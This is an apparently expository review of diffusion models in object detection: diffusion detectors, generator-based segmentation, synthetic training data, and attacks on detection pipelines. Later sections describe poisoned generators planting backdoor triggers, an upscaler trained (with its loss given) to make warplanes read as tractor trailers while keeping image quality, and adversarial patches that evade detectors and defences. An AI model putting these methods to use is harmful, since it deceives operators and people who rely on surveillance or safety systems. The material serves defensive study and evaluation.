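More boxes can also bring more false alarms. After the detector was trained further on CrowdHuman, increasing the number of boxes from 1,000 to 3,000 raised the share of people it found from 96.2% to 98.4%. But its miss rate when few false alarms were allowed worsened from 46.5 to 47.7. With 1,000 boxes and three steps, the detector also found 98.4% of people, and this miss rate improved to 45.7, so extra steps were the better choice in this test.

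### Later diffusion detectors and their rivals

Random starting boxes work badly when objects are small, narrow and close together, like ships in an aerial photograph of a harbour. In *ReDiffDet*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted DiffusionDet to tilted boxes and tested it on DOTA, a collection of aerial images. This adapted version scored 60.5 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, while many conventional detectors scored about 75. Some of its boxes ended up on the background.

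They add a small network that suggests where to place the starting boxes. On another aerial collection, this alone raised the score from 49.9 to 60.0, and further changes that handle rotation raised it to 68.1. The network also raised DiffusionDet's AP on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, from 43.2 to 45.0 after a shorter training run than the original. This gives up some of the original simplicity, because a learned component again chooses where the search begins.

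Other developers changed the noising process or what it acts on. *DeFloMat* (2025) uses flow matching to move boxes along straight paths in medical scans. *REXO* (2025) denoises three-dimensional boxes from radar signals, and *DiffusionLane* (2025) denoises the starting points and angles of road lanes.

DiffusionDet adds noise only to the boxes and predicts the class names alongside them. In *Modular Diffusion Models for Structured Visual Recognition*, Ommer and Sigal (2026) first denoise the boxes and then run a second diffusion process for the class names. They also tried adding noise to boxes, names and object outlines together. That version's score fell from 46.9 to 45.7 with more steps, which they attribute to mismatches such as a person's box paired with the label "bicycle".

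They compared their detector with others that use the same image encoder, ResNet-50:

| Detector | Uses diffusion | AP on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| DETR | No | 42.0 |
| DiffusionDet, four steps | Yes | 46.6 |
| Modular Diffusion Models | Yes | 50.5 |
| DINO-DETR | No | 50.9 |
| RT-DETRv2 | No | 53.4 |
| DEIM-RT-DETR | No | 54.3 |

Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that DiffusionDet trailed DINO-DETR. The newer diffusion detector has almost caught up with DINO-DETR, but conventional detectors have moved further ahead. Ommer and Sigal point out that the last two systems in the table have specialised components that a diffusion detector could also adopt, although they did not test this. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a conventional detector whose largest version, with a different encoder, exceeds 60 AP and still runs in real time. A developer who only wants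 the most accurate boxes at a given speed therefore has little reason to choose diffusion.

### A detection head on a diffusion model's features

To remove noise from a photograph of a street, a network has to represent what streets and cars look like. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) used these representations to detect objects. They took a diffusion model trained on unlabelled photographs and kept its weights fixed. Their program adds a set amount of noise to a photograph, runs the network once without generating a picture, and copies the features from three of its layers. A detection head, a smaller network trained on labelled photographs, turns the features into boxes and class names.

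The researchers were mainly interested in resistance to adversarial perturbations. They trained and tested the detectors on PASCAL VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs. One attack was designed to make the detector mislabel objects, another to make it misplace the boxes, and the third was an existing method called CWA. The table gives mean average precision, the mean of the average precision scores for all classes. At higher noise steps, the program added more noise to the photograph.

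| Head and noise step | No attack | Attack on names | Attack on positions | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, step 60 | 59.2 | 36.5 | 43.6 | 39.9 |
| Convolution, step 90 | 55.4 | 28.5 | 35.9 | 35.1 |
| Attention, step 60 | 59.3 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 33.2 |
| Attention, step 90 | 58.5 | 28.1 | 30.6 | 25.6 |

The best of these detectors kept between 62% and 74% of its score under attack. At step 120, its score was only 45.4 without an attack, but it stayed between 41.9 and 44.0 under attack. The paper gives the same four figures for both heads at this step, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

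These results show some resistance, but they don't include a conventional detector under the same attacks, so we can't tell how much of the resistance comes from diffusion. Yagoda and colleagues acknowledge that the best networks with adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, do better than their method on both clean and attacked images. Their method takes much less compute to train.

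They also tried adversarial training on their own detector. One version then scored 57.0 without an attack and between 56.3 and 57.2 with one. The attacks may have barely changed the score because they failed to find a harmful perturbation. The team's image classification experiments give reason to suspect this, since one classifier built on diffusion features was right 49% of the time under a standard attack but only 5% of the time under AutoAttack, which combines several strong methods. The detection experiments did not include AutoAttack, printed patches or tampered weights.

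### Asking an image generator to colour the objects

In April 2026, Gabeur, Long and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an image generator to mark objects directly. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, they trained Nano Banana Pro further on its usual data mixed with a small share of visual analysis tasks, and called the result Vision Banana. A user can upload a photograph and ask for a picture in which the skateboard is pure yellow and everything else is black. Ordinary software then collects the pixels close to yellow.

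Nano Banana Pro may not be a diffusion model, but a similar approach works with Stable Diffusion. In *Diffusion Model as a Generalist Segmentation Learner*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion to turn noise into the latent of a greyscale mask, conditioned on the photograph and a text prompt.

A mask marks the pixels that belong to an object, whereas a box gives only its outer limits. Software can draw a box around a mask, but a small error in the mask can cause a large error in the box. Suppose a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the generator leaves a speck of the same colour 60 pixels to the right. The mask is almost perfect, but a box around all the coloured pixels is 100 pixels wide, and its IoU with the true box is only 0.4.

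Some masks don't separate individual objects. If a user asks the model to colour all cars blue, a row of five parked cars may become one blue strip, which shows where the cars are but not how many there are. To separate them, Gabeur and colleagues ask the model to give each car its own colour.

They tested the model on several collections that it had not trained on. The table compares it with the best rival that also had not trained on data from the test collection, and with the best rival that had. Each row uses a different score out of 100.

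| Task and test collection | Vision Banana | Best rival without such training | Best rival with such training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling every pixel of street scenes (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 (SegMan-L) |
| Separating individual objects (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5 | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 61.2 (SAM 3 with Llama 3.2) |
| Finding an object from a description (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83.8 (X-SAM) |
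| Finding an object from a question that needs reasoning (ReasonSeg) | 79.3 | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 65.0 (LISA) |

Vision Banana scores best in every row among the systems without special training, but specialist systems with such training clearly beat it in the first three rows. None of these scores is AP for boxes, so they don't show whether Vision Banana finds pedestrians better than DiffusionDet.

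The large lead on individual objects owes much to another model. In most of that test's questions, the requested object is absent. Gabeur and colleagues had not trained Vision Banana to return an empty picture, so they first asked a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whether the object was there. The final score roughly multiplies the quality of the masks by a score for recognising whether the object is present:

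| System | Mask quality | Presence score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Banana with Gemini | 56.0 | 0.84 | 47.5 |
| DINO-X | 55.2 | 0.38 | 21.3 |
| SAM 3, trained on this collection | 66.1 | 0.82 | 54.1 |

With Gemini's presence score, DINO-X would have reached about 46 (55.2 × 0.84), almost the same as Vision Banana. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier systems would also benefit from a helper like Gemini.

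### Errors in the coloured picture

A generator doesn't fill an object with one exact colour. The shade drifts slightly, and thin bands of mixed colour appear at the edges. Gabeur and colleagues therefore wrote a program that groups neighbouring pixels if their colours are close enough to that of a starting pixel:

√((R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)²) ≤ 14

Suppose the starting pixel is pure yellow, with red, green and blue values of (255, 255, 0). A pixel of (249, 248, 5) is 10.5 away and joins the group. A pixel of (247, 243, 6) is 15.6 away and is left out, although most people would call both yellow. If half of a bus differs this much in color from the starting pixel, the program may count two buses.

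The opposite error happens when the generator gives two objects nearly the same colour. The program joins separate patches of similar colour if they are fairly close together, because a lamp post may divide one car into two visible parts. It can't tell a divided car from two cars given similar colours with a gap between them, so it may join those too.

The program also deletes any patch smaller than 0.02% of the image, to remove specks. In a 1,000 by 1,000 image, this is 200 pixels, so a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 18 tall would be deleted even if the generator had coloured every pixel correctly.

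Other mistakes come from the generator itself. In the examples that Gabeur and colleagues publish, Vision Banana merged several post boxes into one object, divided "the crowd" into individual people and missed some people altogether. On crowded scenes its mask quality was 41.2, compared with 67.7 for SAM 3. The comparison may be partly unfair to Vision Banana, because the reference masks came from earlier work in the SAM family and Vision Banana's masks tend to be slightly smaller and finer, but this does not explain why it missed people.

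If Gemini wrongly reports that an object is present, Vision Banana receives an instruction to colour something that isn't there. The published scores don't separate objects invented this way from other errors.

A general image editor without this training is harder still to use as a detector. *Show Me the Answer* (2026), a study of locating items on chart dashboards, did not score image generators. These generators may redraw the chart, change its labels or colours, or replace the whole dashboard. A mark on the redrawn chart may then point to something that was not in the original.

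Another obstacle is that running a generator such as Nano Banana Pro takes far more computing than running a small specialist model, according to Gabeur and colleagues. A conventional detector can process dozens of video frames per second, so a generator is better suited to unusual requests about single photographs, such as finding only the crescent-shaped croissants.

### Variation between runs and unreliable confidence

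DiffusionDet starts from different random boxes each time, so two runs on the same photograph can give different results. Chen and colleagues trained five copies of the detector and ran each with ten sets of random boxes. Most of the fifty scores were close to 45.7 AP, so they concluded that the detector is reliable.

However, a stable average can hide changes in individual photographs. If 1,000 hard-to-see pedestrians each had a 50% chance of detection in any run, the total found would usually stay within about 30 of 500. Yet about half of the pedestrians would change from found to missed, or the reverse, from one run to the next. The test on COCO doesn't show how often this happens with DiffusionDet. An operator can make the result repeatable by using the same random boxes each time, but the detector will then miss the same pedestrians in every run.

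Wang and colleagues reduce the variation in their masks by running the model several times and averaging the latents. This smooths out specks and ragged edges. But if half the runs include a partly hidden cyclist and half do not, averaging removes the disagreement from the final picture without determining which runs were right.

Confidence scores don't solve this problem unless they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. AP can't test calibration because it depends only on how the boxes are ranked by confidence. If a developer halved every confidence score, AP would stay the same, but a car programmed to brake for any pedestrian scored above 0.5 would ignore most of them. None of the scores reported above for these detectors measures calibration, and a mask from Vision Banana comes with no confidence score.

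Ommer and Sigal use the variation between runs as a sign of uncertainty. They drew 1,000 samples for each of several photographs and coloured the areas where the samples disagreed. The outline of a bird behind leaves varied, and some samples found objects that were hard to make out. The set of samples is more informative than a single answer, but the evidence consists of example pictures. If the bird appears in 700 samples, the chance that it is there isn't necessarily 70%. To test this, a developer would have to collect many objects that appear in about 70% of samples and check how many exist.

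## Training object detectors on generated images

A conventional object detector learns from photographs in which people have drawn a box around every object. Such photographs are scarce for difficult conditions. ExDARK, a collection of low-light photographs, has 7,363 images, compared with 118,287 in COCO (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *FICGen*). Developers therefore use diffusion models to generate extra training images, but the detector also learns from any mistakes in those images.

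### Generating a scene, or changing an object in a real one

*ODGEN* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) chooses the bounding boxes before generating the image. It measures how many objects of each class appear in a set of real photographs, and their sizes and positions. It then creates a random layout with similar statistics, such as a bus on the left and two motorcycles on the right. A fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion generates a picture of each object alone. The program places each picture on its own blank canvas, at the position of its box, and a ControlNet uses the stack of canvases to guide the model as it generates the whole scene. The boxes in the layout become the labels, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

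Another method starts with a real, labelled photograph. An inpainting model regenerates one object, such as a car, and a program pastes the result back into the scene. The old labels still apply if the new object belongs to the same class and fills the same bounding box. Fewer labels can be wrong because the rest of the scene is real, but every new image repeats an existing background and layout.

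### When the picture and the labels disagree

Suppose a layout contains a bus, a car and a pedestrian. The generator draws the bus correctly, puts the car 20 pixels too far to the right, omits the pedestrian and adds a cyclist. A detector trained on this image, with the layout as its labels, learns to report a person where the road is empty and to place boxes slightly off target.

If a generated image contains a cyclist with no label, the training program treats that part of the image as background. A common training loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gives to the labelled answer. If the detector gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.9, "background" gets 0.1 and the loss is 2.3. If it gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.1, "background" gets 0.9 and the loss is only 0.1, so training pushes the detector to overlook cyclists.

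*ODGEN* shows similar mistakes in a simplified version of its method, which neither gives each object its own canvas nor encodes each class name separately. A traffic light appeared in the box for a bus, and a car in the box for a traffic light. When the names were encoded separately but the objects shared a canvas, two overlapping motorcycles merged into one. A detector trained on 200 real road traffic images scored 35.3 mAP. Adding 5,000 images generated by the simplified version lowered the score to 25.5, while adding 5,000 from the full method raised it to 39.2. Images from four rival generators lowered it to between 17.2 and 22.8. On MRI scans, which had only two classes and almost no overlapping objects, the simplified version did nearly as well as the full one.

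The full method also includes a classifier that checks each box and deletes the label if the box contains no object. This raised mAP by 0.3 to 1.5 points. But the classifier only checks whether a box contains an object, not whether the object matches the label, so it could accept a traffic light in a box labeled as a bus. It also doesn't check for extra objects outside the boxes.

### Six small datasets

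Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*, tested inpainting on six collections of images. They took 200 labelled real images from each and added 50, 100 or 200 generated ones. The generator was FLUX.1-Fill, with a small set of added weights for each class of object. They trained the detector YOLOv7 three times per condition, with different random seeds, and compared each run with a run on real images alone that used the same seed. After choosing the number of generated images on validation data, they measured the result on separate real test images:

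| Dataset | mAP, real images only | mAP with generated images (± spread over three runs) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 21.40 | 31.58 ± 1.58 | +10.18 |
| Underwater | 6.02 | 11.30 ± 4.79 | +5.28 |
| Robotmaster | 18.58 | 21.64 ± 18.90 | +3.06 |
| Cotton | 8.14 | 10.97 ± 1.44 | +2.83 |
| Aquarium | 35.93 | 35.50 ± 0.90 | −0.43 |
| Road Traffic | 44.77 | 41.98 ± 0.33 | −2.79 |

The mean gain was 3.02 points, but it depends heavily on MRI. Without that dataset, the mean falls to 1.59.

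Several of these gains are uncertain because the results varied between seeds. On Robotmaster, the runs varied by far more than the 3-point gain. On MRI, the three runs without generated images had a spread of 9.41 points, almost as large as the gain. With only three pairs of runs, the average change must be about 2.5 times the spread of the individual changes to be significant at the 5% level in a standard t-test. Only one of the 18 validation comparisons (six datasets, three amounts of generated images) meets this threshold. In that comparison, 200 generated images lowered the Road Traffic score by 6.06 points, with a spread of 0.98. One significant result in 18 could be chance, but all three amounts lowered the validation score on this dataset, and the test score fell too.

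Three runs are too few to rule out real gains elsewhere. All three runs also used the same generated images, so the spread between them doesn't show how much the result would change with a new set. Choosing the best of several noisy results also tends to exaggerate a benefit. The largest validation gain on MRI was 17.9 points. The best result on Aquarium was a gain of 0.9, which became a small loss on the test images.

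Planning which objects to generate did not clearly help. Choosing them at random raised the validation score by an average of 2.9 points. A strategy that favoured rare sizes, shapes and positions raised it by 2.4, and one that also favoured the detector's weakest classes raised it by 1.0. Félix and colleagues used the strategy based on rare sizes, shapes and positions for the final test because it improved the score in 12 of 18 comparisons, while random choice did so in 11.

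The score rose in 7 of 18 comparisons and fell in 11 when edits were filtered out for spilling outside the mask, leaving an obvious seam or changing too little. On Robotmaster, too few images passed the filter, so the program filled 95 of 350 places with unfiltered ones.

Standard image quality scores predicted the change in mAP no better. The correlation between FID and the change in mAP was only 0.12. The strongest correlation was −0.41, for a score that measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover. Wider coverage unexpectedly went with smaller gains, but 18 overlapping observations are weak evidence. For now, developers have to retrain the detector to find out whether a set of generated images helps.

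*ODGEN* reports larger gains on the same six collections, of 2.6 to 22.7 points with YOLOv7, including 2.8 on road traffic. It used 5,000 generated images per collection. The test protocols also differed, so the two sets of results don't show which method is better.

### Replacing real photographs or adding to them

Ye, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Object Fidelity Diffusion for Remote Sensing Image Generation*, varied the mixture of real and generated images for a detector of objects such as ships and airports in aerial photographs. The scores appear to use a single IoU threshold of 0.5:

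| Training images | mAP | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Generated only | 45.67 | −7.17 |
| Half real, half generated | 50.74 | −2.10 |
| All the real images | 52.84 | |
| All the real images, plus half as many generated | 53.92 | +1.08 |
| All the real images, plus as many generated | 54.38 | +1.54 |
| All the real images, plus twice as many generated | 54.74 | +1.90 |
| All the real images, plus three times as many generated | 54.82 | +1.98 |

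Generated images helped when added to real ones but were a poor substitute for them, and going from one generated image per real image to three added only 0.44 points. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in low light, where their detector scored 38.6 with real photographs, 26.7 with generated ones and 40.1 with both. Training on the generated images first and the real ones afterwards raised the score slightly, to 40.6.

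The benefit also tends to shrink as the amount of real data grows. When *ODGEN* added 20,000 generated images to 80,000 real photographs from COCO, mAP rose by only 0.5 points.

### Captions, layouts and newer generators

A developer with few photographs has to decide how closely generated images should follow them. In *Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data*, Trabucco, Wani and colleagues (2025) compared images generated from captions alone with images generated from captions and edge maps. They used 80 kinds of object from four datasets and generated ten images for each real one. An existing detector, OWLv2, then labelled the generated images, so the labels did not depend on the generator following a set layout, but they included any mistakes OWLv2 made.

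When the captions and edge maps came from the same few training photographs, captions alone usually produced better detectors. An edge map fixes the outlines of a scene, so a small set of them produces many similar images. When both came from a larger, more varied set of real photographs, using them together worked better, raising the score by an average of 34% over training on real images alone.

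A developer with little data should not expect this gain, because the extra captions and edge maps came from real photographs that the detector did not train on. Anyone who had those photographs could label them and train the detector on them directly. Trabucco and colleagues use the captions and edge maps to simulate a future program that invents realistic layouts, and their result shows how much such a program might help.

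Using a newer image generator may not help. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, trained detectors entirely on images from five text-to-image models, using only the name of an object as the prompt. They tested each detector on real photographs and on new images from its own generator:

| Source of training images | Year of release | AP on real photographs | AP on images from the same generator |
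|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | | 20.2 | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 11.9 | 25.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 11.0 | 47.7 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 6.5 | 50.1 |
| Lumina 2 | 2025 | 6.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 3.1 | 69.5 |

The newest model produced the least useful training images. Most of the team's analysis covers image classifiers, where the trend was similar across thirteen generators. Given a short prompt, newer models tend to produce similar pictures, with the object clearly visible in the centre and a plain or blurred background. Real photographs also show objects at the edge of the frame, half hidden or badly lit.

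Generated images are also weak in fine texture, some of which is lost before generation begins. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through a diffusion model's encoder and decoder and trained a classifier on the results. Its accuracy on images filtered to show only fine detail fell from 51.6% to about 38%.

Detailed captions written from real photographs made the generated images more varied and improved the classifiers, but had little effect on texture. The experiment used only generated images, so it doesn't show whether adding Qwen-Image's pictures to real ones would do harm.

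A model's more attractive images can be less useful for training detectors. Ye and colleagues found that when they added captions to their layouts, experts judged the generated aerial images more beautiful but less realistic, and the gain in mAP fell by 1.15 points.

### Validation on images from the same generator

Such a test can be misleading, as the last column of the generator table shows. A developer who used only generated test images would choose Qwen-Image, the worst of the five generators on real photographs. This happens because the detector has learned patterns particular to the generator's images, and the test images contain the same patterns.

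*ODGEN* found a smaller gap. A detector trained on its generated images scored 20.4 on other generated images and 9.7 on real ones, while a detector trained on real photographs scored about the same on both. Wang and colleagues report that a detector scored higher on their generated low-light scenes (42.5) than on real ones (37.2), and take this as a sign that the gap between generated and real images has narrowed. Another explanation is that the generated objects are easier to detect, which would fit the poor results of training on them alone.

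### Rare cases and inherited bias

A generator that imitates the training data may leave out the situations that matter most for safety. *ODGEN* samples the width-to-height ratio of each bounding box from a normal distribution fitted to the real photographs. Suppose the boxes around pedestrians have an average ratio of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A person lying across the road might have a ratio of 2.5, which is 21 standard deviations from the average, so the program would practically never sample such a box. Inpainting with inherited labels can't add such a case either, because it reuses existing boxes.

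Developers can write unusual layouts by hand, but the generator still has to draw them correctly. If its training data includes few people in wheelchairs, it may draw a standing person or a distorted chair where the layout specifies a wheelchair user, and the detector will learn the wrong appearance for that label. A generator that usually shows one group of people in a certain role can pass that bias on to the detector in the same way.

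Some evidence suggests that generated images can help with difficult classes. Trabucco and colleagues report gains of about 50% for the hardest classes and 13% for the easiest. However, percentage gains look larger when the starting score is low, since adding five points to a score of 10 is a 50% gain, but adding them to a score of 50 is only a 10% gain. The hardest classes were also the ones on which the detector did worst, and were not necessarily rare.

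### Poisoned generators

Someone could also tamper with the generator. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with image classifiers. They trained a diffusion model on pictures in which one class carried a faint pattern, and the model reproduced the pattern whenever it generated that class. The generated pictures had correct labels, so checking the labels would not have exposed the tampering. A classifier trained on a mix of these pictures and clean real ones learned to associate the pattern with the class.

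On small images, the most effective pattern then made the classifier choose the attacker's class 99.6% of the time. With a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion and larger images, two patterns succeeded 46.5% and 63.7% of the time. On ordinary images, the backdoored classifiers were about 85% accurate, compared with 82.4% for one trained on real images alone, so a developer who tested only for accuracy would have concluded that the poisoned generator helped. Two standard defences also failed: removing parts of the network that ordinary images rarely activate, and searching the finished classifier for a hidden trigger.

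*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) reports high attack success rates against traffic-sign classifiers. The team didn't test object detectors. Detectors also learn to connect visual patterns with class names, so a similar attack is plausible, but these experiments don't show how often it would work.

### Testing on real photographs, class by class

These results justify testing every detector on real photographs that were not used to train it or to generate its training images. The developer should compare the detector with one trained only on real images, over several runs, and report results for each class separately. If nine classes gain 3 points each and the cyclist class loses 15, the average across all ten still rises by 1.2 points.

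In the aerial study, the average hides such differences. Of the five generators that Ye and colleagues compared, their own had the best average, but the detector trained with its images scored lowest on stadiums (52.7, against 61.7 for the best rival) and on storage tanks (44.4 against 52.5). Ye and colleagues call such gaps marginal, but they would probably matter to an operator who needs to find storage tanks.

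Rare classes also need enough test photographs. If a detector finds all 20 wheelchair users in a test set, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it finds all 300 in a larger set, that upper limit falls to 1%. Collecting these photographs may cost much of what the developer hoped to save, but generated images can't replace them in the test.

Developers who check a sample of generated images by hand can find missing, misplaced and unlabelled objects, and may also notice that every pedestrian looks alike. Neither this check nor testing the detector on real photographs is likely to expose a faint backdoor pattern, because people may not notice the pattern and ordinary test photographs don't contain it. Developers therefore also need to know who trained the generator and whether anyone has altered its weights since.

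## Attacks on detection systems that use diffusion models or upscalers

Object detectors often receive images that other programs have already changed. Suppose a camera watches the edge of an airfield. An upscaler enlarges its small images of distant objects, a second program cleans them, and a detector then reports people, vehicles and aircraft. An attacker who wants the detector to miss a person or mistake a plane for a truck can interfere with the scene, the upscaler or the cleaning program without touching the detector.

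### Printed patterns in front of the camera

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a detector miss or mislabel the object carrying it. A patch covers only a small part of the scene, so it needs much stronger colours and shapes than a perturbation spread over every pixel of a digital image. Early patches looked like garish noise, which people noticed and software could find.

Diffusion models have made adversarial patches look more like ordinary pictures. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) started with a picture that Stable Diffusion had generated from a short prompt, such as one for a dog, and repeatedly adjusted it to lower a detector's confidence that the wearer was a person. Each time, they also added noise and denoised the picture with the same prompt, which helped keep the dog recognisable. In a survey, 114 people rated these patches natural in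 69% of votes, compared with 14% for patches made with a GAN and 3% for an older noise-like patch.

The natural-looking patches were less effective than the noise-like one. Lin and colleagues scored each detector on a scale where its results on unaltered photographs count as 100. Their best all-round patch lowered the average across nine detectors to 32, while the noise-like patch lowered it to 20. An unadjusted generated picture in the same position lowered it to 66, so about half of the best all-round patch's effect came from pasting a picture over part of the person. The team also printed patches on T-shirts and filmed two people about two metres from a webcam. One detector's score on the wearers fell to about 23, both indoors and outdoors.

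Natural-looking patches also got past a defence called Segment and Complete, which finds patches in an image and removes them. *AdvLogo* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested it digitally on seven detectors. The defence raised the detectors' average score by up to 19.4 points with noise-like patches, but by at most 1.2 with AdvLogo's patches, which also looked like dogs. Lin and colleagues saw no improvement with their patches, and suggest that the defence had learned only what noise-like patches look like.

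A patch that works in a digital test may still fail on a real T-shirt. It has to survive printing, placement and recapture by a camera, as *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes. *AdvScene* (2026) adds changes in viewpoint, lighting and distance to these. Many papers report only digital tests. For example, *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists an earlier patch whose makers could see only the detector's confidence scores. The patch cut average precision by 43 points within 110,000 queries, but nobody had tested it physically.

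Recent physical tests confirm the threat at close range. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), the detector failed to report volunteers who wore patches while going about normal activities. The controlled tests used distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, and the paper treats 1.5 metres as far range. A camera at an airfield might be 15 metres away or more. At 15 metres, a patch covers only a hundredth as many pixels as at 1.5 metres, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the patches would work there.

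Tests of defences have a similar gap. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) combines a filter with adversarial training. It reports a perfect defence against two kinds of adversarial clothing, each tested on 192 images from recorded videos. But the makers of the clothes designed them against a detector with no defence. The paper argues that this is more realistic, which may be true of someone who buys a ready-made shirt, but an intruder who knows about the defence would design a new pattern against it.

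### Upscalers trained to mislead the next model

Attacks on upscalers usually require access to the images. An attacker can perturb the low-resolution image to spoil its enlargement, or tamper with the upscaler's training data so that a trigger in later images activates a backdoor. Some upscalers also copy texture from a sharper reference image of a similar scene, and whoever supplies that image could alter it instead.

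In February 2026, Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, showed that an attacker who controls the upscaler's weights needs neither access to the pictures nor a trigger. Their method, AdvSR, came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It trains an upscaler to restore pictures well and, at the same time, to make the next model mistake war planes for tractor trailers. The training loss for each picture is:

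−ln p(label) + λ · (restoration error)

Here p(label) is the probability that the next model gives to a chosen label, and λ sets the importance of a faithful picture. The label is the true class for most pictures, but "tractor trailer" for warplanes. If the next model gives an enlarged warplane a 2% probability of being a tractor trailer, the first term is 3.9. If the upscaler changes the details so that this probability rises to 90%, the term falls to 0.1. Training therefore rewards details that look harmless to a person but push the next model towards the wrong answer.

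Duba-Sullivan and colleagues trained three upscalers this way and compared each with an honest version that had learned only to restore pictures. The next model was YOLOv11, in a version that names the main subject of a picture. They tested it with 5 and with 20 possible classes. In each cell below, the honest upscaler's result comes first:

| Classes | Upscaler | PSNR (higher is better) | War planes labelled as trailers | Accuracy on other classes |
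|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SRCNN | 26.6 → 26.0 | 4% → 82% | 98.5% → 97.0% |
| 5 | EDSR | 27.5 → 26.3 | 4% → 68% | 98.0% → 97.5% |
| 5 | SwinIR | 27.3 → 27.6 | 4% → 80% | 98.0% → 98.0% |
| 20 | SRCNN | 26.1 → 23.4 | 0% → 24% | 89.9% → 84.7% |
| 20 | EDSR | 26.9 → 20.3 | 0% → 14% | 90.1% → 87.8% |
| 20 | SwinIR | 26.1 → 20.6 | 0% → 26% | 90.3% → 85.4% |

The tampered SwinIR with five classes is the most worrying case because its PSNR was slightly better than the untampered version's. A buyer who checked only image quality would have had no reason to reject it. The 80% rate represents 40 of the 50 warplane pictures in the test, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

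With 20 classes, the attack was weaker and easier to notice. The typical error in SwinIR's pictures almost doubled, from about 13 to 24 brightness levels out of 255, and the pictures had visible flaws and distorted colours. Only 26% of the war planes were labelled as trailers, but 60% received some wrong label, compared with 10% for an upscaler that had not been tampered with. A 60% error rate would be enough for an attacker who only wants the plane to go unrecognised. The Oak Ridge team has since reported a refined attack that works with more classes and is harder to see.

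These experiments tested a classifier, not an object detector. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues write that their approach can extend to other tasks if an attacker changes the first term of the loss, but they did not test this. They also used only one kind of downstream model and one pair of classes.

None of the three upscalers tested is a diffusion model, and all three produce the enlarged picture in a single pass. A diffusion upscaler adds more invented detail, which might give an attacker more room to hide misleading texture, and its PSNR is often low even without tampering. However, its random starting noise changes the fine detail from run to run, which might make a precise attack harder to train.

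### Spotting a tampered upscaler from its pictures

*Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen, September 2026) presents a tool that looks for traces of AdvSR in enlarged pictures. For each picture, it computes 256 numbers that measure how much of the variation is at each level of detail, from coarse, like the outline of a plane against the sky, to fine, like grain in the paint. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the picture came from a tampered upscaler. The tool does not need the upscaler's weights or access to the model that processes the picture next.

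The team trained the tool in three ways. The table shows how often it judged a picture correctly:

| Upscaler that made the test pictures | Tool trained on this upscaler | Tool trained on the other two | Tool trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 84.5% | 50.0% | 85.6% |
| EDSR | 97.0% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| SwinIR | 96.2% | 86.4% | 96.2% |

The 50% for SRCNN means that the tool classified every picture as clean, including the tampered ones. It had learned to look for a sharp increase in very fine detail, which tampering caused in EDSR and SwinIR, but in SRCNN tampering mostly reduced that detail. Checking more pictures from the same upscaler wouldn't have helped, because the tool was wrong about every tampered one.

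An operator who buys an upscaler of an unfamiliar design therefore can't take a clean result as proof of safety. Diffusion upscalers could also cause false alarms, because they add a lot of fine detail even when they haven't been compromised. Reid and colleagues did not test any diffusion upscalers.

### Cleaning an image with a diffusion model

Purification tries to remove faint, digitally added perturbations from an image before it reaches the detector. The same process can strip protective noise from a photograph, but here it defends the system. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, which adds a moderate amount of noise to the image, using the same formula as in training, and then has a diffusion model remove it.

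On a scale from −1 to 1, a common limit on the attacker's change to each pixel value is about 0.063. By step 100 of the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, each original value has been scaled to 95%, which shrinks the change only to 0.059. But the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, more than five times as large. The diffusion model was trained on clean photographs, so it tends to rebuild the plane and the runway without the attacker's pattern.

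Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distribution of attacked images more like that of clean images. But too much noise also removes the picture's content. A large plane would survive more noise than a person only ten pixels tall, so a noise level that works for the plane may erase the person.

Purification doesn't require any change to the model it protects, and in principle it works against attacks that nobody has seen before. However, it is slow, since DiffPure runs the diffusion network dozens of times per image.

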